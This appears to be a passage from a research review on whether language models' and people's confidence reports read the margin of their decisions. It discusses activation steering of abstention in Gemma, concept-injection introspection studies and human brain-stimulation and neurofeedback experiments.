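Researchers can tell whether a monitor reads the margin of a decision or retrieves the answer again only by disturbing a single decision while leaving the underlying knowledge intact. Suppose Gemma is asked for the capital of France, and a disturbance narrows the margin by which it chooses "Paris" on that one occasion. Its confidence would fall if the monitor reads the margin, but not if the monitor retrieves the capital again. Editing Gemma's weights to weaken its memory of the capital wouldn't separate the two possibilities. If Gemma still answered "Paris" but by a narrower margin, its confidence would fall in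 either case.

### Steering a model towards abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a model's confidence affects what it does. Four models answered questions with four options, and later answered them again with a fifth option, to abstain. The researchers steered Gemma's internal state at the last token before the answer. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. A mediation analysis, which divides an effect among possible routes, attributed 67% of the steering effect to a shift of probability between abstention and the four answer options, and 26% to a change in the rule that relates confidence to abstention.

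The steered state clearly controls abstention, but it also produces the answer. Abstaining was one of the possible answers, so the experiment didn't hold the answer fixed. The researchers built the steering direction by comparing trials where the best real option beat abstention by a wide margin with trials where the margin was narrow, so it is partly a direction for choosing a real option.

The mediation result is also less informative than it looks. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the fifth option was more probable than any other. The proposed mediator was the change in the gap between the fifth option and the most probable of the others, and that gap determined whether Gemma abstained.

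The results without steering are more informative about monitoring. For GPT-4o, the probability of the chosen answer, measured before the model had the option to abstain, predicted later abstention much better than question difficulty did. In all four models, confidence stated in a separate prompt improved the prediction further, although it was worse than the answer's probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence and the answer's probability correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Abstention therefore seems to depend on more than the answer's probability. Kumaran and colleagues call this consistent with a second-order account but not proof of one. The models stated their confidence after rereading the question and their answer, so they could also have been evaluating the answer afresh.

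A probe at Gemma's last token before the answer recovered 39% of the variance in stated confidence, about twice as much as at the same point in the trivia experiment, probably because all the options were already in the text and the model could evaluate them before choosing. Probes at the end of the question, before the options appeared, recovered almost none of this variance.

### Injected concepts

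Researchers have also changed internal states unrelated to confidence to test whether models can report them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025), Lindsey added patterns for known concepts to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. The pattern for "all caps", for example, was the activations for a prompt in capital letters minus those for a control prompt. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. They reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so the information must have come from inside the network.

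One experiment comes close to holding the answer fixed. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as Claude Opus 4.1's own reply, and in its next turn the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before the inserted word, the model accepted the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's judgment of its reply depended on its earlier internal state. However, the injection may have made "bread" seem relevant to the conversation, in which case a monitor that checked afresh whether the word fitted would also have accepted it.

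Later studies narrowed the interpretation of the yes-or-no reports. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that injections made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to answer "yes" to any question, which entirely explained its apparent success at detecting them. When the injection was in an early layer, the model could still tell which of ten sentences had received it, with up to 88% accuracy. In Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), large open models could detect that something was unusual but could not reliably identify it, and they guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". Singh and colleagues found that models could not reliably distinguish an injection from a change to the input, and suggest that the models are detecting anomalies in general.

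*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task designed to meet these objections. The prompt contained ten labelled tokens. The researchers injected a concept at one of them or at none, and the model had to give that token's label or answer "none". Only its first output token counted. The table gives averages over six sets of labels. Guessing a position would be right 10% of the time.

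| Model | Correct position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Injecting random patterns of the same size brought accuracy below chance. Writing the concept words into the prompt, without an injection, also gave low accuracy. So neither the size of the disturbance nor the words explain the reports. But the researchers had selected the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so accuracy would probably be lower for other concepts.

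They traced the reports to two small groups of attention heads. In each model, 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it named. When the gate heads' outputs came from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' position on 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' on 3–5%. According to Zou and colleagues, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also found a two-stage process, in which early features that carry evidence of an injection suppress later features that produce the default answer "no".

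This is good evidence that a language model can detect some of its own states, since the report changes with the intervention while the text stays the same. But an injected concept is not a decision variable, so a model that can identify the token where someone intervened may have no information about how narrowly it favored one answer over another.

### Stimulation and neurofeedback in people

Nobody can set X_act to a chosen value in a human brain, but researchers can disturb regions that may carry it. Fleming, Maniscalco and colleagues (2015) did this in *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence*, the study mentioned earlier, where a magnetic pulse to the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, changed confidence but not accuracy. In one experiment, 17 people judged which side of a screen contained a striped pattern. In another, 18 people judged whether a pattern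 was horizontal or vertical. They gave one answer with the left hand and the other with the right. The pulse came either 100 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared or immediately after the response.

The effect on confidence depended on whether the pulse hit the hemisphere that controlled the responding hand. This pattern did not differ significantly between pulses before the response and pulses after it, which came too late to change the answer. In a separate group of 17 people, pulses over the primary motor cortex had no such effect.

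Fleming and colleagues suggest that the premotor cortex may hold evidence for each response, so that a pulse on the unused side strengthens the rejected answer. The pulse would then change something like the decision variable, and it should lower confidence in both correct answers and errors. In their regressions for pulses before the response, a pulse on the unused side lowered confidence in correct answers by 0.03 points in the first experiment and 0.19 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with a pulse on the side in use. But it raised confidence in errors by 0.19 and 0.13.

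Confidence thus moved towards the middle of the scale from both directions, as it would if the pulse added noise to the ratings, an explanation Fleming and colleagues also consider. If it is right, the pulse may have disturbed the monitor's signal without changing the evidence behind the decision. Motor activity may also affect confidence in more than one way. In *Revealing subthreshold motor contributions to perceptual confidence*, people were more confident on trials with partial motor activation, whichever hand it involved.

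Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2016) altered the confidence signal itself in *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*. They trained a program to distinguish high from low confidence in brain scans of people judging moving dots. Ten people, who did not know the purpose of the training, then tried to enlarge a disc on a screen. The disc grew when activity in their frontal and parietal areas came closer to the program's pattern for high confidence or, in other sessions, for low confidence. Afterwards, their confidence had changed in the trained direction in 16 of 20 cases, with no change in accuracy.

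The researchers chose the pattern because it predicted confidence, so any kind of monitor could produce this result. Another analysis of the scans, more relevant to access, used a second program to decode which direction of motion people had perceived. The strength of the program's output was a rough measure of the evidence behind the decision. Output strength predicted whether people were right, but after correction for multiple comparisons, output strength in any single brain region did not predict how confident they were. If confidence came straight from that evidence, we would expect output strength to predict both. But scans are a crude measure of X_act, and output strength in two visual regions did significantly predict confidence before the correction.

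### Unnatural states, unused information and redundant routes

If an intervention puts a network into a state that no input would produce, a monitor that reads internal states might not respond as it normally does, and an anomaly detector might respond for the wrong reason. Lindsey lists this as a limitation of concept injection.

In the study of stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction, to measure how far their interventions had moved Gemma's activations. They concluded that the altered states stayed within the natural range, but this is true only of the gentler steering. The stronger steering gave similarities of 0.992 to 0.995, while 95% of pairs of ordinary trials had a similarity of at least 0.997. The measure is also insensitive, since it barely distinguishes the states for two different questions. A better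 defence of the interventions is that equally large changes at the next token had no effect on confidence. Swapping also avoids much of the problem, because each transplanted state comes from a real trial.

Probes don't create unnatural states, but they can find information that the network doesn't use. In Gemma, probes recovered the stated confidence from the token after the line break, where no intervention affected the ratings. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge similar care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information. The same caution applies to the probe results from the abstention study.

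A null result can mislead in the opposite direction, because a network may carry the same information by several routes. Kumaran and colleagues repeated their experiments on Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Restoring the line break after corrupting the response brought back much of the model's confidence, but ablating the line break had no effect. The end of the written reasoning carried similar information, so the model could apparently do without the line break. Similarly, blocking the direct route from the line break to the final colon had an effect in Gemma's short prompt but not in its longer one. The null result at the colon before the answer could have the same cause.

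A monitor may also respond to some changes and miss others of similar size. Zou and colleagues compared concepts that models located well with concepts they located badly. In the signals that the gate heads use to direct attention, the well-located concepts produced changes only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large, but those changes matched the patterns the heads respond to 1.2 to 1.8 times as well. An experimenter who alters the decider's state in a direction the monitor doesn't read will find no effect, even if the monitor reads the margin well.

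Multiple-choice questions would allow a more direct test, because the answer is a single token. Researchers could widen or narrow the gap between the top two options in the model's internal state before it answers, confirm that it still chooses the same option, and ask for its confidence in the same run. They could then restore the original state, leave the text unchanged, and ask again. If the confidence ratings depend on the decision state, they should follow the altered gap in the first run but not after the state is restored. The intervention would have to change the gap without changing the model's evaluation of each option, which may be difficult if the network uses the same features for both.
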